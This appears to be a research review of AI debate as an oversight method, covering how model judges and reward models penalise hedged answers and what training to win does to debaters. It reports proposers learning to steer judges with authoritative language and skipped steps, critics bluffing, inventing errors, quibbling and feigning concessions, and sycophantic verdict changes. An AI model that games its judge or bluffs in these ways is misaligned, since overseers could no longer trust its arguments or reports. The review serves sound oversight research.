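Hedging lowered the share of GPT-4's correct answers that GPT-4o accepted by 19 percentage points, but the drop was only 7 points for correct answers from Microsoft's Bing chatbot. GPT-4o also rejected more of GPT-4's wrong answers when they were hedged (89% instead of 82%), so hedging made it more likely to judge an answer incorrect, whether or not it was. GPT-4 Turbo was the exception, accepting slightly more of GPT-4's correct answers when they were hedged and slightly fewer of Bing's.

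The judges had the reference answer, so they didn't need to treat a hedge as evidence of whether an answer was correct. But some of the hedges look like refusals. One answer begins "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", so it may be unclear to a judge whether what follows counts as an answer.

The second part is closer to debate. The judge sees a right and a wrong answer to the same instruction and has to pick the right one without a reference answer. This table shows how often the judge succeeded.

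| Judge | Both plain | Both hedged | Both emphatic | Right one hedged, wrong one emphatic | Right one hedged, wrong one plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0% | 78.9% | 78.6% | 52.2% | 46.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 88.5% | 87.2% | 86.8% | 75.8% | 72.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 77.3% | 81.0% | 79.2% | 63.4% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 92.9% | 91.4% | 92.2% | 88.8% | 86.3% |
| GPT-4o | 93.3% | 93.1% | 92.8% | 90.3% | 88.3% |

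When both answers had the same tone, accuracy hardly changed, which supports the idea that the effects of boldness cancel out when both debaters are bold. But they cancel only on average, and individual verdicts can still change. When both answers were hedged, Llama 3 8B changed its verdict on 22% of the pairs, about half for the better and half for the worse.

All the judges did worse when only the right answer was hedged, a situation the experiments with human judges never included. The effect on GPT-4o was fairly small, but hedging the right answer while leaving the wrong one unhedged still raised its error rate from 6.7% to 11.7%.

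The last two columns also show that a plain wrong answer fooled every judge slightly more often than an emphatic one did. A debater trained against these judges would therefore learn to leave out its doubts, but might not learn to add emphatic phrases such as "without question."

In a smaller test, nine annotators, three for each wording, judged 100 factual answers with the reference answer in front of them. They were right 87.3% of the time on plain and emphatic answers and 87.0% on hedged ones. People favoured confident speakers in the experiments on financial advisers and weight estimates, but those participants had no answer key, so the results don't conflict. The comparison with model judges shows that tone can sway them even on a task where people ignore it.

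The penalty can also be large enough to reverse a ranking. With Llama 3 70B as judge, GPT-4o's answers beat GPT-3.5 Turbo's 58.6% of the time, but only 22.8% of the time after the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's answers. Different prompts for the judge helped somewhat but didn't solve the problem.

EMBER has two limitations that matter for debate. It adds hedges regardless of how likely the answer is to be right, so it can't show whether a judge would reward a justified hedge. It also leaves out numerical probabilities, which human readers tolerate better than "I'm not sure".

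### Reward models

In RLHF, developers usually train a reward model to predict people's preferences and use its scores to train the main model, rather than asking a person to rate every answer. If reward models give hedged answers lower scores, a debater may have learned to avoid hedging before its first debate.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, including the leader on a standard ranking. They compared "The answer is X" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X". Ideally, a reward model that knows the subject would rank the possible answers in this order:

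1. correct and plain
2. correct and hedged
3. wrong and hedged
4. wrong and plain

All five models ranked a plain wrong answer above a hedged wrong answer, the reverse of the correct order. When the correct answer was hedged, their accuracy at picking it over a wrong answer fell by 22.6% on average. Preference training therefore penalises uncertainty, at least in the scores it uses. Fein and colleagues didn't test how much of this penalty the main model learns.

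They also found a fairly simple remedy. A reward model represents each answer as a long list of numbers, *h*. Subtracting the average *h* for plain answers from the average *h* for hedged answers with the same content gives a direction *p* that represents hedging. The remedy replaces *h* with *h* − α(*p*·*h*)*p*, which reduces the part of *h* that points in that direction and removes it completely when α = 1.

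This reduced the penalty in all five models, while their average accuracy on a general test stayed at 70.1%. The corrected models still preferred plain answers on questions where they could identify the right answer, but preferred hedged ones where they couldn't, which is much closer to rewarding honest doubt. In a debate, though, the debater is usually better informed than the judge. A debater that is rightly confident in an answer might lose by stating it plainly if the judge can't identify it as right.

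Fein and colleagues also labeled answers as low, medium or high confidence, and checked whether each reward model's preferred label matched how often the model was right. The correlation ranged from almost 0 to 0.35. Removing the preference for particular labels raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model, but full removal lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another. The second model's label preferences had apparently been sensible, and it needed a gentler correction.

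Developers have already overcorrected for length in some reward models. Older models preferred long answers, so developers chose training data to remove that preference. Fein and colleagues found that several newer models penalise length, sometimes choosing a short wrong answer over a long correct one. So developers can change a known bias, but a judge trained too hard to reward expressions of doubt might start to favour evasive answers.

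### Does the penalty remain in newer judges?

Researchers still treat confidence as a problem in general-purpose judges. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) includes a test set of 500 questions in which wrong answers begin with phrases like "It is definitively established that" and correct ones with phrases like "It is possible that". *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) counts assertiveness among 12 biases and reports that strong judges, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were highly susceptible to several of them. That finding doesn't show that assertiveness in particular affected Claude.

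How much tone matters seems to depend on the judge's instructions. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) made one of two candidate answers more assertive and measured how far the probability of each verdict moved. The shift was 4 to 11 percentage points with an ordinary prompt. It was 8 to 14 points with a second prompt, apparently because the judge gave an assertive answer extra credit for qualities like fluency and authority. With a third prompt, it was at most 2 points. A developer who asks a judge to grade a debate on how authoritative each side sounds may create some of the bias that debate is supposed to withstand.

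Letting the judge reason before it answers may help too. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that this made judges more consistent under every bias tested, including a preference for longer answers and for answers that a majority endorses, but it did not test for a bias towards confidence.

The judges named here are well behind the best models of late 2026. In EMBER, stronger judges were generally less sensitive to tone, so the penalty for hedging may be smaller today. But GPT-4o was one of the strongest judges in EMBER and still rejected many hedged correct answers, so today's more capable models may still penalize hedging.

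### A forceful falsehood against a plain truth

These tests changed only the wording, but in *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Agarwal and Khanna (2025) let the speakers write their own arguments. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. One copy of a model explained the correct answer neutrally. Another, instructed never to express doubt, argued for a false answer with force and emotion. A third copy chose between them and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. Neither speaker could reply to the other.

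Agarwal and Khanna wanted to know how confidently the judge was wrong, as well as how often. They turned the rating into a fraction and multiplied it by a second measure of confidence, based on the probability the model gave to its own verdict. A rating of 4 out of 5 and a probability of 0.92 give a combined confidence of 0.8 × 0.92 = 0.736. Their main measure is then

(total confidence in wrong verdicts) ÷ (total confidence in all verdicts).

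Suppose a judge gets two of ten questions wrong with a confidence of 0.9, and the other eight right with a confidence of 0.6. It is wrong 20% of the time, but the measure is 27% (1.8 ÷ 6.6) because the judge was more confident in its wrong answers.

All five judges, open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, sometimes accepted the falsehood, often with high confidence. They were usually less confident when they were wrong, but Phi-4, one of the two largest, stayed fairly confident.

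Agarwal and Khanna tested the effect of length by giving both speakers the same word limit and varying it from 30 to 300 words. Most judges did best at about 90 to 120 words. Above that, some got worse while Phi-4 stayed steady. Very short answers may not give the judge enough information, and long ones may leave more room for emotional appeals. The usual limits in debate experiments, 100 to 150 words, are close to the best range.

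One example question is what a share price that has risen for years will do next year. The correct answer is that it could rise or fall, and the false one is that it will keep rising. Judges were seldom misled on finance questions, so a confident prediction doesn't always beat an honest "it could go either way". However, the judges may have already known the correct answer.

The experiment doesn't show that forcefulness caused the errors. The false speaker was emotional as well as confident, and was defending something many people believe. The experiment had no version with a neutral false speaker, so some judges might have chosen the same falsehoods anyway. In EMBER, an emphatic wrong answer was less persuasive than a plain one, which also suggests that something other than emphasis contributed to the errors.

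### Better advocates

Skill in arguing is easier to study when no speaker has to defend the wrong answer. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) used 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the human judges had disagreed. Four models wrote arguments for both sides of every case. Twenty model judges then each read one argument for each side, always written by different models. Some of the judges were the same model with different amounts of reasoning.

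Each advocate was equally likely to argue either side, so it should win about half its cases if the judge decides only on the law and the facts. But stronger advocates won between 58% and 71% of cases on average, depending on the judge. The strongest advocate won between 63% and just over 90% of its cases against the weakest.

A judge that picks winners almost at random can score well on this measure, because no advocate will have an advantage. Suttle and Lillis therefore ran two more tests. In one, they reversed the order of the two sides. In the other, the judge decided a case without any arguments, and later decided it again after reading a single argument against its original decision. The second test resembles consultancy with a consultant who disagrees with the judge.

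| Judge | Average win rate of stronger advocates | Verdict changed when the order was reversed | Verdict changed after a one-sided argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61% | 11% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 18% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 61% | 17% | 17% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 69% | 24% | 74% |
| Qwen3 32B | 70% | 26% | 93% |
| GPT-5 nano | 59% | 58% | 82% |

The table gives each model's version with the most reasoning, except for GPT-5 nano, where it gives the version with the least. In the last two columns, the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro replaces Gemini 3 Pro.

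GPT-5 nano was easy to persuade and couldn't tell which of two arguments was better, although the first column alone makes it look as hard to sway as the large models. The top three judges mostly kept their own view when only one advocate argued. When both sides argued, the more skilled advocate still had about a 60% chance of winning.

When the prompt also contained Claude Sonnet 4.5's earlier decision, followed by a user's argument against it, the model changed that decision 55% of the time instead of 11%. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. They think presenting two sides largely removes the problem, because there is no longer one user's position to agree with. This advantage of debate does not depend on the quality of the arguments.

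It is less clear what made an advocate strong, though legal substance was part of it. When Suttle and Lillis gave an advocate a summary of the arguments from the real case and had it argue against a copy without the summary, the informed copy won more often in all eight comparisons. The advantage was mostly small, with win rates of 51% to 59% for GPT-5.1 and 56% to 68% for GPT-4o, the weaker advocate. An advocate's skill also usually swayed judges less in Irish cases than in American ones, though the difference was statistically significant in only about a third of the comparisons. The models probably know less Irish law, so they may have been less able to recognise a good argument.

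The Qwen judges favoured the side that made more arguments, while Gemini 3 Pro favoured the side that made fewer. This differs from the experiments on human opinions, where the number of claims was closely linked to persuasion.

Two law graduates also compared pairs of arguments for the same side. Both ranked GPT-5.1 highest, as the model judges did. The model judges consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive, but neither graduate ranked it lowest. The model judges were apparently responding to something the graduates didn't value. It could be tone, but Suttle and Lillis didn't measure how confident the arguments sounded. The graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 pairs, so their judgments aren't a reliable standard either.

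Debaters that are copies of one model should differ less in skill. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) found that the outcome of debates on TruthfulQA depended on the judge's general ability and changed little when the debaters were more capable. The paper attributes this to debate's adversarial format, in which better arguments on both sides offset each other.

### When the judge can't check

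A judge may also be wrong because it lacks the facts. Kenton and colleagues (2024) separated this problem from a lack of ability by using nine tasks of different kinds. In some, the debaters had read an article that the judge couldn't see, though software confirmed their quotations. In others, such as mathematics, logic and general knowledge, the judge had the same information as the debaters but was usually a weaker model. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters and the consultant.

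Judges were more accurate in debate than in consultancy on every task. Assigned consultancy is a weak baseline, though, so comparing debate with the judge answering alone is a more demanding test.

| Judge | Article hidden from judge | Same information, text only |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Debate no better | Debate worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Debate better | Debate slightly better |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Debate better | No clear difference |
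| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Debate better | Debate worse |

Debate helped mainly when it gave the judge facts it didn't have, though judges did even better when they could read the article themselves. When the judge already had the information, debate helped little or did harm. Gemini 1.5 Pro was as capable as the debaters, so its result is weaker evidence about supervising a stronger model.

Kenton and colleagues had a model choose the most persuasive of four drafts for each speech, which made debaters win more often against other debaters but didn't make judges clearly more or less accurate. Cutting debates from three rounds to one had no significant effect on accuracy either, which is weak evidence against the hope that rebuttals expose errors. Letting the judges reason before deciding tended to lower their accuracy, perhaps because weaker judges trusted their own reasoning over better reasoning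 from the debaters. The later finding that explicit reasoning makes judges more consistent may not carry over to debates in which the debaters know more than the judges.

All the debaters were more persuasive when they argued for the correct answer. However, their earlier training had encouraged honesty, which may have made them worse at defending falsehoods.

The open versions of the protocols, in which the model argues for its own answer, are closer to ordinary use. The model chose correctly on 88% of questions in tasks with articles, 84% in other text tasks and 71% in tasks with images. In open consultancy, judges were about as convinced by the consultant's wrong choices as by its right ones. They were much better at noticing wrong choices in open debate, but sometimes rejected right ones.

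Which version gives more accurate verdicts therefore depends on how often the model is right. Judges were more accurate in open consultancy when the article was hidden. On the other tasks, the strongest judge was about equally accurate in open consultancy and debate, and weaker judges were less accurate in debate. In training, though, the model learns to repeat errors that the judge accepts, so catching wrong choices may be worth some loss of accuracy elsewhere.

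Newer judges can accept claims just as readily. *When does debate help a weak judge?* mentions an experiment with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 in which the judge always agreed with the consultant, so its accuracy was 60.8%, the rate at which the consultant was right. A judge that accepts everything can't be favouring confident claims over hedged ones, so tone doesn't explain its mistakes.

A model judge that can check the facts may still defer to a claim of expertise. In one example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a judge assessed whether an AI system had moved a database correctly. It confirmed for itself that all 200 rows had arrived and scored the work 0.99. When it had also received a false assessment from a supposed expert, it confirmed the same 200 rows but scored the work 0.70 and failed it. A debater could claim expertise as easily as it could claim certainty.

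## What training to win does to debaters

If judges give speakers extra credit for sounding sure, training debaters on those judges' verdicts should make the debaters bolder and the judges less accurate. But judges mostly haven't become less accurate, and in several experiments their accuracy rose as debaters got better at winning. The prediction that debaters become bolder has held up better, at least for critics, which learned to stop conceding and, in some conditions, to bluff.

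### More persuasive debaters, more accurate judges

Khan and colleagues didn't train their debaters but used best-of-N selection, keeping the most persuasive of N drafts of each speech. The debaters could quote from a science fiction story that the judge hadn't read. With 16 drafts of each speech to choose from, judges reached these accuracies:

| What the judge had | Model judge | Human judge |
|---|---|---|
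| Only the question and two answers | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

The researchers also ran a tournament between 20 debaters of different strengths. Debaters were more persuasive when they defended the right answer, and this advantage was larger for the stronger debaters. As a result, judges were more accurate when they heard two strong debaters than when they heard two weak ones.

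Selection had the opposite effect in consultancy. Consultants improved most at defending wrong answers, so judges became less accurate. Khan and colleagues think earlier training had already made the models good at defending right answers, which left more room for improvement on wrong ones.

Stronger debaters quoted more genuine text and invented fewer quotations. Model judges were even more accurate when debaters could only quote the story, which suggests that the debaters' own arguments helped the wrong side more than the right one.

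Arnesen and colleagues trained their debater, a small model called Llama 3 8B, by having it debate copies of itself. At each turn the model wrote two speeches for the same side, and training made it more likely to write the kind that left the judge more confident in that side. The judge was GPT-4 Turbo, which the researchers had trained on human verdicts to make it better calibrated and less inclined to agree with whoever was speaking.

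The fully trained debater won 67% of its debates against other versions of itself, up from 31% before training. Judges became 4 percentage points more accurate. Ansh Radhakrishnan at Anthropic had earlier tried to train debaters and found no significant improvement. Consultants also became more convincing with training, but judges who heard them became no more accurate.

Debaters and consultants learned different habits. The trained debater quoted 96% more words from the story than before training. The trained consultant quoted about 70% less, though that change was barely significant, and nearly everything it quoted in its second speech repeated quotes from its first. Debaters that did well with the training judge also did well with GPT-4o, which wasn't used in training (a correlation of 0.98). For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, so they had probably learned some tricks that worked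 mainly on the training judge.

These results count against the view that training on verdicts must reward empty rhetoric. But the debaters were assigned answers to defend, so they weren't supposed to concede, and neither team measured how sure the debaters sounded. Khan and colleagues' models often conceded anyway when arguing for the wrong answer, so the team changed the prompts and the choice of wrong answers to make this less common.

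A debater that quotes more can still overclaim. In one transcript from Arnesen and colleagues, two copies of the fully trained debater argue about why a family is travelling through space. One claims that the story explicitly describes a missionary effort, and cites a character's remark about having lots of babies. The other claims that the story explicitly gives money as the motive, and quotes a grandfather boasting about his fortune. Neither quotation explains why the family is travelling. A single transcript can't show whether training made such claims more common, but it does show that training didn't eliminate them.

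The opponent's rebuttals probably did little to punish exaggeration. Judges were right 77% of the time in debate and 75% of the time when they read two cases written separately, compared with 68% in ordinary consultancy. They were also as accurate after one speech per side as after two. Most of the benefit seems to have come from seeing evidence for both answers. Arnesen and colleagues suggest that an opponent also helps during training, because an unsupported claim looks weaker beside a speech full of evidence.

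### Training a proposer and a critic together

When the experimenter assigns the answers, training can't change which answer a model chooses. In the 2026 experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the model chooses its own answer. A proposer writes a solution to a mathematics problem, and a critic comments on it. Both are the same model, from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash family, with different instructions. Each can think in private before writing for the judge.

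The judge is a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which doesn't change during training. It solves about two thirds of the problems on its own. The proposer starts slightly below that level but soon overtakes it.

The proposer and the critic split a reward of 1 according to the judge's eight votes on the final answer. This makes the game constant-sum, so one player can gain only at the other's expense. Bad formatting and going over the word limit also carry penalties. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

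They compared this with two other ways of training the same model. In one, the judge read the solution without a critic. In the other, the model received a reward for matching the correct answer, which shows roughly how well training could go with a perfect judge.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | With further training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% | Fell |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% | Stayed near the peak |
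| Correct answers | 77.3% | Levelled off |

The critic raised peak accuracy by 2.1 percentage points, which is 45% of the 4.7-point gap between training with the judge alone and training with the correct answers. The gain is modest and comes from few runs: four with a critic, three without and one with the correct answers.

The results after the peak matter more. Without a critic, the judge approved more and more solutions while fewer of them were right. In a field with no answer key, developers wouldn't know when to stop training, so a method that stays near its peak is much safer.

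Some of this stability might be due to slower learning, which could delay judge hacking as well as improvement. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter of its usual value to keep the two-player training stable, and only about half of the training examples taught the proposer.

Without a critic, the proposer learned to use authoritative language, skip steps and add comments meant to steer the judge. In one example from late in training, it overlooked some possibilities in a counting problem but repeatedly declared its reasoning clear and correct, and the judge accepted the wrong answer. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 over training.

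With a critic, the proposer didn't develop the same habits, but it still took shortcuts and occasionally claimed a problem was flawed. This is some of the best evidence that an opponent can discourage bluster, although the experiment doesn't separate authoritative language from the proposer's other tricks.

### The critic stops conceding

The critic developed in the other direction. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was right, but late in training it rarely did. Kenton and colleagues had told it that its primary duty was "to the truth, not to winning at any cost", and that it should confirm correct solutions. They also tried telling the critic to give the strongest evidence against the solution and never suggest that it was correct. By the end of training, critics with either set of instructions behaved the same way.

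An honest critic should have conceded more often as training went on, because more of the solutions were correct, reaching about three quarters at the peak. However, the evidence comes from a partly automated reading of the transcripts, without a count of how often the critic conceded on solutions known to be correct. The critic may sometimes have made fair comments instead of conceding, since one of its main strategies was to point out steps that the proposer really had skipped.

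The critic probably could have learned to recognise correct solutions. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues rewarded the same model for classifying solutions as right or wrong, and it learned to do this fairly well. That doesn't prove that the critic in the debates recognised correct solutions when it objected to them.

The reward still gave the critic a reason to object, as in the earlier calculation about a critic that believes a solution. Besides pointing out skipped steps, the critic learned to quibble about the wording of problems, for example by asking whether a number should be real or complex. These quibbles rarely won a majority of the votes, but a quibble that changes one vote out of eight earns 0.125, while a concession that the judge believes earns nothing. If the reward had required a majority, most of the quibbles would have earned nothing too.

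In one example, the proposer correctly solves a problem about logarithms. The critic accuses the proposer of contradicting itself and claims that the solution contains a "single, outcome-changing error". That phrase comes from the honest instructions, which tell the critic to look for such an error if the solution is wrong. The judge works through the algebra and rejects the objection. The critic bluffed despite the honest instructions, and their wording made the bluff sound more convincing.

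Training also led debaters to ignore dishonest instructions that made winning harder. Kenton and colleagues told some proposers to write convincing solutions with wrong answers. These proposers soon began solving the problems instead, because honest solutions won more votes, and they reached about the same peak accuracy as proposers with normal instructions. But when the researchers also told the critic to mislead a weakened judge, the critic kept inventing errors throughout training because those errors won it votes.

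### Word limits, weaker judges and draws

How boldly the critic argued depended partly on how much it could write. In early runs without a word limit, its comments became much longer, and it won on almost every problem because the judge favoured length. Khan and colleagues had seen a similar bias in debates with speeches of 100, 200 or 300 words, where the longer speeches did better.

Kenton and colleagues tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words. At 150 words the critic became more aggressive, using bold type and emphatic language, and sometimes dominated the debate. The proposer's accuracy held steady. The researchers don't consider word limits an ideal restraint, because even 150 words may be too few for a critic to explain a subtle mistake.

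A weaker judge made the critic much less honest. The researchers stopped the judge from reasoning before its verdict and kept its response under 50 words, so it could hardly solve the problems by itself. The critic then mainly bluffed, misquoting the solution or falsely claiming that the proposer had misread the question, often in bold or capital letters, and it easily swayed the judge. Froeb and colleagues' model of courtroom argument would predict this, since both sides in the model exaggerate more when the court is worse at judging.

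When the proposer could reply with a rebuttal, the weakened judge focused more on the mathematics, and the proposer became almost as accurate as it had been with the normal judge and no rebuttal. But the debates became more heated, because the proposer, too, started using capitals and accusing the critic of bad faith.

Kenton and colleagues also tried allowing draws, which should make it easier for a critic to agree with a solution it believes is correct. In these preliminary runs, performance was similar to or worse than when training without a critic. They did not report how often critics conceded, so draws may still make critics more candid, but that would be of little use if the proposer stopped improving. A critic could also settle for a safe draw instead of challenging an error that is hard to explain.

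### How the proposer can improve while the critic bluffs

A less candid critic could help to train a more accurate proposer because, even if the critic is unfair, the proposer only needs to do better, on average, with right solutions than with wrong ones.

Suppose the judge accepts a right solution with probability *a* and a wrong one with probability *b*. If a proportion *p* of the proposer's solutions are right, its average reward is *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*, which equals *b* + *p*(*a* − *b*). Increasing *p* therefore raises the average reward as long as *a* is greater than *b*, and raises it more when the gap is wider.

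In an example with invented numbers, 75% of the solutions are right. The critic objects to every one, but its objections are more convincing when the solution has a real mistake.

| | No critic | Critic that always objects |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts a right solution (*a*) | 95% | 55% |
| Judge accepts a wrong solution (*b*) | 60% | 10% |
| Proposer's gain from being right (*a* − *b*) | 35 points | 45 points |
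| Judge's verdict is correct | 81% | 64% |

The critic makes the judge's verdicts much less accurate, because the judge now rejects many correct solutions, but it also gives the proposer a stronger incentive to be correct. Arcadia Alignment makes the same general point, that the proposer's accuracy can rise even if the judge's doesn't, as long as the judge's signal is informative on average.

This can go wrong in two ways. If the critic's bluffs work equally well against right and wrong solutions, *a* and *b* become equal and the proposer can't learn from the verdicts how to be right. The proposer might also find a kind of wrong solution that the judge accepts more readily than right ones, and training would then favour it.

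In the main experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the judge did much better than in this example. They measured the correlation between its verdicts and the truth, so accepting a wrong solution and rejecting a right one both counted as errors. The correlation fell steadily without a critic but stayed stable for much longer with one.

A similar experiment, which Kenton and colleagues discuss alongside their own, came closer to the example. It used easier mathematics problems. The proposer became more accurate, while the critic learned to win with spurious objections. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions, apparently because of the critic's harsh and emotive language. Using a stronger judge slowed this but didn't prevent it.

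In one version of that experiment, the critic spoke twice. It learned to begin by agreeing that the solution looked correct, and then to attack it in its final speech, when the proposer could no longer reply. So a concession in a debate isn't always a sign of honesty, because a critic can learn to use one as a tactic.

The two experiments differed in several ways that might explain why only one kept the judge reliable. Kenton and colleagues point out that the other team's model could already solve most of its problems, which they think is why the team had to handicap it by limiting how long it could reason. Their own critic also had a strict word limit and never got a second turn.

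### Does the critic need training at all?

If a fixed critic were good enough, developers could write honest instructions for it and avoid training it to ignore them. Arcadia Alignment, whose simulated training had shown that adding a critic helped in programming, also tested whether a more strongly optimised critic is better for the proposer. For each problem, a model wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and, in some tests, 20 replies to each critique. The researchers then worked out which solutions would win if each player chose its best option from a given number of samples.

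For *N* options ranked from worst to best, the chance that a best-of-*n* player picks the one with rank *r* is (*r*/*N*)ⁿ − ((*r* − 1)/*N*)ⁿ. With 50 options, increasing *n* from 1 to 10 raises the chance of picking the top option from 2% to 18%, and one of the top five from 10% to 65%. This is a useful amount of selection, but full training can select much more strongly.

The main tests covered 28 problems in programming, visual puzzles and computer-checked proofs. Adding an unselected critic helped in programming and proofs. Adding a reply helped further in programming and also helped in puzzles, but it hurt in proofs, where extra thinking by the proposer helped more than debate. Choosing the most persuasive critiques barely changed the proposer's accuracy in any of the three areas.

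The results behind these averages varied by problem. On five of the ten programming problems, stronger selection helped because it found critiques with a working counterexample. On another problem, even the strongest critique had no valid counterexample, and selection made the proposer less accurate.

One programming problem was to find the average number of steps a random walk takes to visit every point of a network. The proposer guessed the wrong formula. A weak critique included tests of several inputs, with an admission that the formula seemed to fit each of them and a claim that it must fail somewhere. The judge still gave the solution a 59% chance of being right. A stronger critique stated confidently that the formula gave 6 for a simple network when the true answer was 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero. The critique was right that the formula failed, but its own answer was also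 wrong, since the correct value for that network is 5.

These tests compare ordinary one-sided critics with more persuasive one-sided ones. They can't show whether selection makes critics less candid, because the instructions already forbade the critics to hedge or concede.

Kenton and colleagues reached a different conclusion about fixed critics. In their preliminary runs, training a proposer against a fixed critic was no better than training it without one, and they concluded that the critic has to learn alongside the proposer. Both results could hold if a proposer needs a lot of training to discover what a fixed critic misses. Arcadia Alignment also suspects that optimising the critic might start to help once the proposer has learned to exploit the unoptimised one. If so, developers who want lasting protection may have to accept a critic that learns to win.

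An experiment with images varied the pressure on the players more systematically. A judge had to identify a picture from 4 of its 36 squares. In consultancy, one player chose all four squares to support its answer. In debate, an opponent chose two of the four. The players exchanged no arguments, so tone couldn't matter, and they could mislead the judge only by choosing squares selectively.

The researchers varied the players' choices from random to the best possible against a judge that had learned only from random squares. As the consultant's choices improved, its own answer became less accurate, by 3 to 23 percentage points across six sets of images. In debate, accuracy changed little. But debate did barely better than averaging the judge's guesses over random squares, and its advantage over consultancy disappeared when the judge could learn how players choose their evidence. In this simple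 setting, the opponent mainly protected the judge from selective evidence that it hadn't learned to expect.

### What mathematics problems can't show about hedging

The training experiments with proposers mostly used problems with a single checkable answer, such as competition problems, which give the proposer little reason to hedge. Kenton and colleagues told the proposer that every question could be solved, and the judge ruled only on its final answer, so a proposer that was 70% sure couldn't earn a better reward by saying so. The researchers didn't measure whether training made the proposer's stated confidence more or less accurate.

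This leaves the critic's concessions as the main evidence about candour, and a concession in mathematics is simpler than most admissions of doubt because the final answer is either right or wrong. In the speed-limit example, where the lower limit has a 70% chance of being the main cause, a critic could truthfully object every time that the case isn't certain. To judge its candour, we would need to know whether it exaggerated the remaining doubt, which a count of concessions doesn't measure.

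Mathematics also gives the judge unusual protection, because a valid proof justifies near certainty and a judge that distrusts both players can try to work out the answer itself. A judge can't check what caused a fall in road deaths by redoing a calculation. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find it harder to tell persuasive arguments from sound ones on questions like this.

Mathematics may make critics look worse than they would in other domains, because the judge has to decide whether the final answer is right, even if the reasoning has a gap. A critic that finds a gap may not know whether the answer is still right, and would have to solve the whole problem to find out. If the judge could assess the reasoning itself, the same objection might be both honest and useful.

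It is uncertain whether habits learned on mathematics would carry over to other questions. Kenton and colleagues found that the reward from a model judge carried over to new problems better than the reward for correct answers, and that the difference grew when they trained on a fifth of the data. They suggest that a judge has much the same weaknesses on every question, while mathematical skills are more specific. An emphatic tone could work on almost any question, so a model might learn it quickly and use it widely.

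But the same network played both the proposer and the critic, and in the main experiment only the critic became markedly more combative, so the model had evidently learned to argue differently in the two roles. This is mildly reassuring for anyone who wants to use a trained proposer as an ordinary assistant, though the experiments didn't test how it would answer a question that called for doubt.

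## Questions with no single right answer

Most debate experiments leave little room for honest doubt. Each question has two possible answers, and the researchers know which is right. A debater who has read the story the question is about can usually be nearly certain of the answer, so hedging would understate what it knows. The experiments therefore mostly compare a confident case for the right answer with a confident case for the wrong one. They don't test whether a judge would prefer a confident case to one whose doubts are justified.

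The judge may be able to give a probability, but answering that the evidence doesn't settle the question almost never counts as correct. A rare exception is the share-price question in Agarwal and Khanna's experiment, where the correct answer was that the price could rise or fall.

Counting correct verdicts also misses some of the harm that bold debaters could do. Suppose the better-supported answer proves right on 70 of a hundred questions like the one about the speed limit. One judge ends every debate 70% sure of that answer, while bold debaters push another judge to 99%. Both judges get 70 questions right, but the first has an average Brier score of 0.21 and the second has 0.29, where lower is better. Studies by Michael and colleagues and by Rahman and colleagues scored their judges' probabilities and found overconfidence, but a well-informed person could have settled most of the questions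 they used.

Nobody can be sure whether a forecast is right until later. Moral questions and many professional judgement calls may never have an agreed answer.

### Foxes, hedgehogs and fame

The best-known evidence that bold thinkers are popular but inaccurate comes from political forecasting. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock studied 284 pundits, who made 82,361 predictions according to *Why Pundits Get Things Wrong*. Most questions had three possible outcomes, and the pundits rated the likelihood of each from 0 to 10. On average they did slightly worse than chance, picking the right outcome less than a third of the time, as the science writer Jonah Lehrer notes in his introduction to an interview with Tetlock.

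Tetlock used a questionnaire to place each expert on a scale from hedgehog to fox. He asked them, for instance, which of the two they thought they resembled, and whether they could usually see how both sides in a conflict might be right. Thinking style made a difference to accuracy, but doctorates, policy experience, access to classified information and political leanings did not.

Foxes beat hedgehogs on both calibration and discrimination, according to *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, a summary of the book. Discrimination means giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. Since the foxes did better on both, their advantage didn't come only from caution.

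Foxes also changed their minds more readily, moving their beliefs by 59% of the amount they should have, compared with 19% for hedgehogs. Knowing a subject well raised experts' confidence more than their accuracy. This is a concern for debate, where the debaters usually know more than the judge.

Pundits who got more media attention tended to be less accurate. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that an expert who wants a lot of media attention shouldn't be diffident. He also said that the very best political experts gave Hillary Clinton about a 70% chance of winning the 2016 election, while the most overconfident gave her 95% or 98%. All favoured the loser, but the 70% forecast has a better Brier score, 0.49 compared with 0.96 for the 98% forecast. We can't tell from a single election whether 70% was the right number.

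In WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*, Tetlock says hedgehogs would be overrepresented among the experts who made the most far-sighted predictions of the past 50 years, even though foxes are more accurate on average. Anyone who chooses experts by their most famous success will therefore tend to choose hedgehogs.

This is only indirect evidence about judges. Television producers choose guests partly to entertain, and they don't have to decide who is right. Fame may also lead experts to make bolder predictions, rather than the reverse. Tetlock's experts gave their forecasts to a researcher and weren't trying to beat an opponent.

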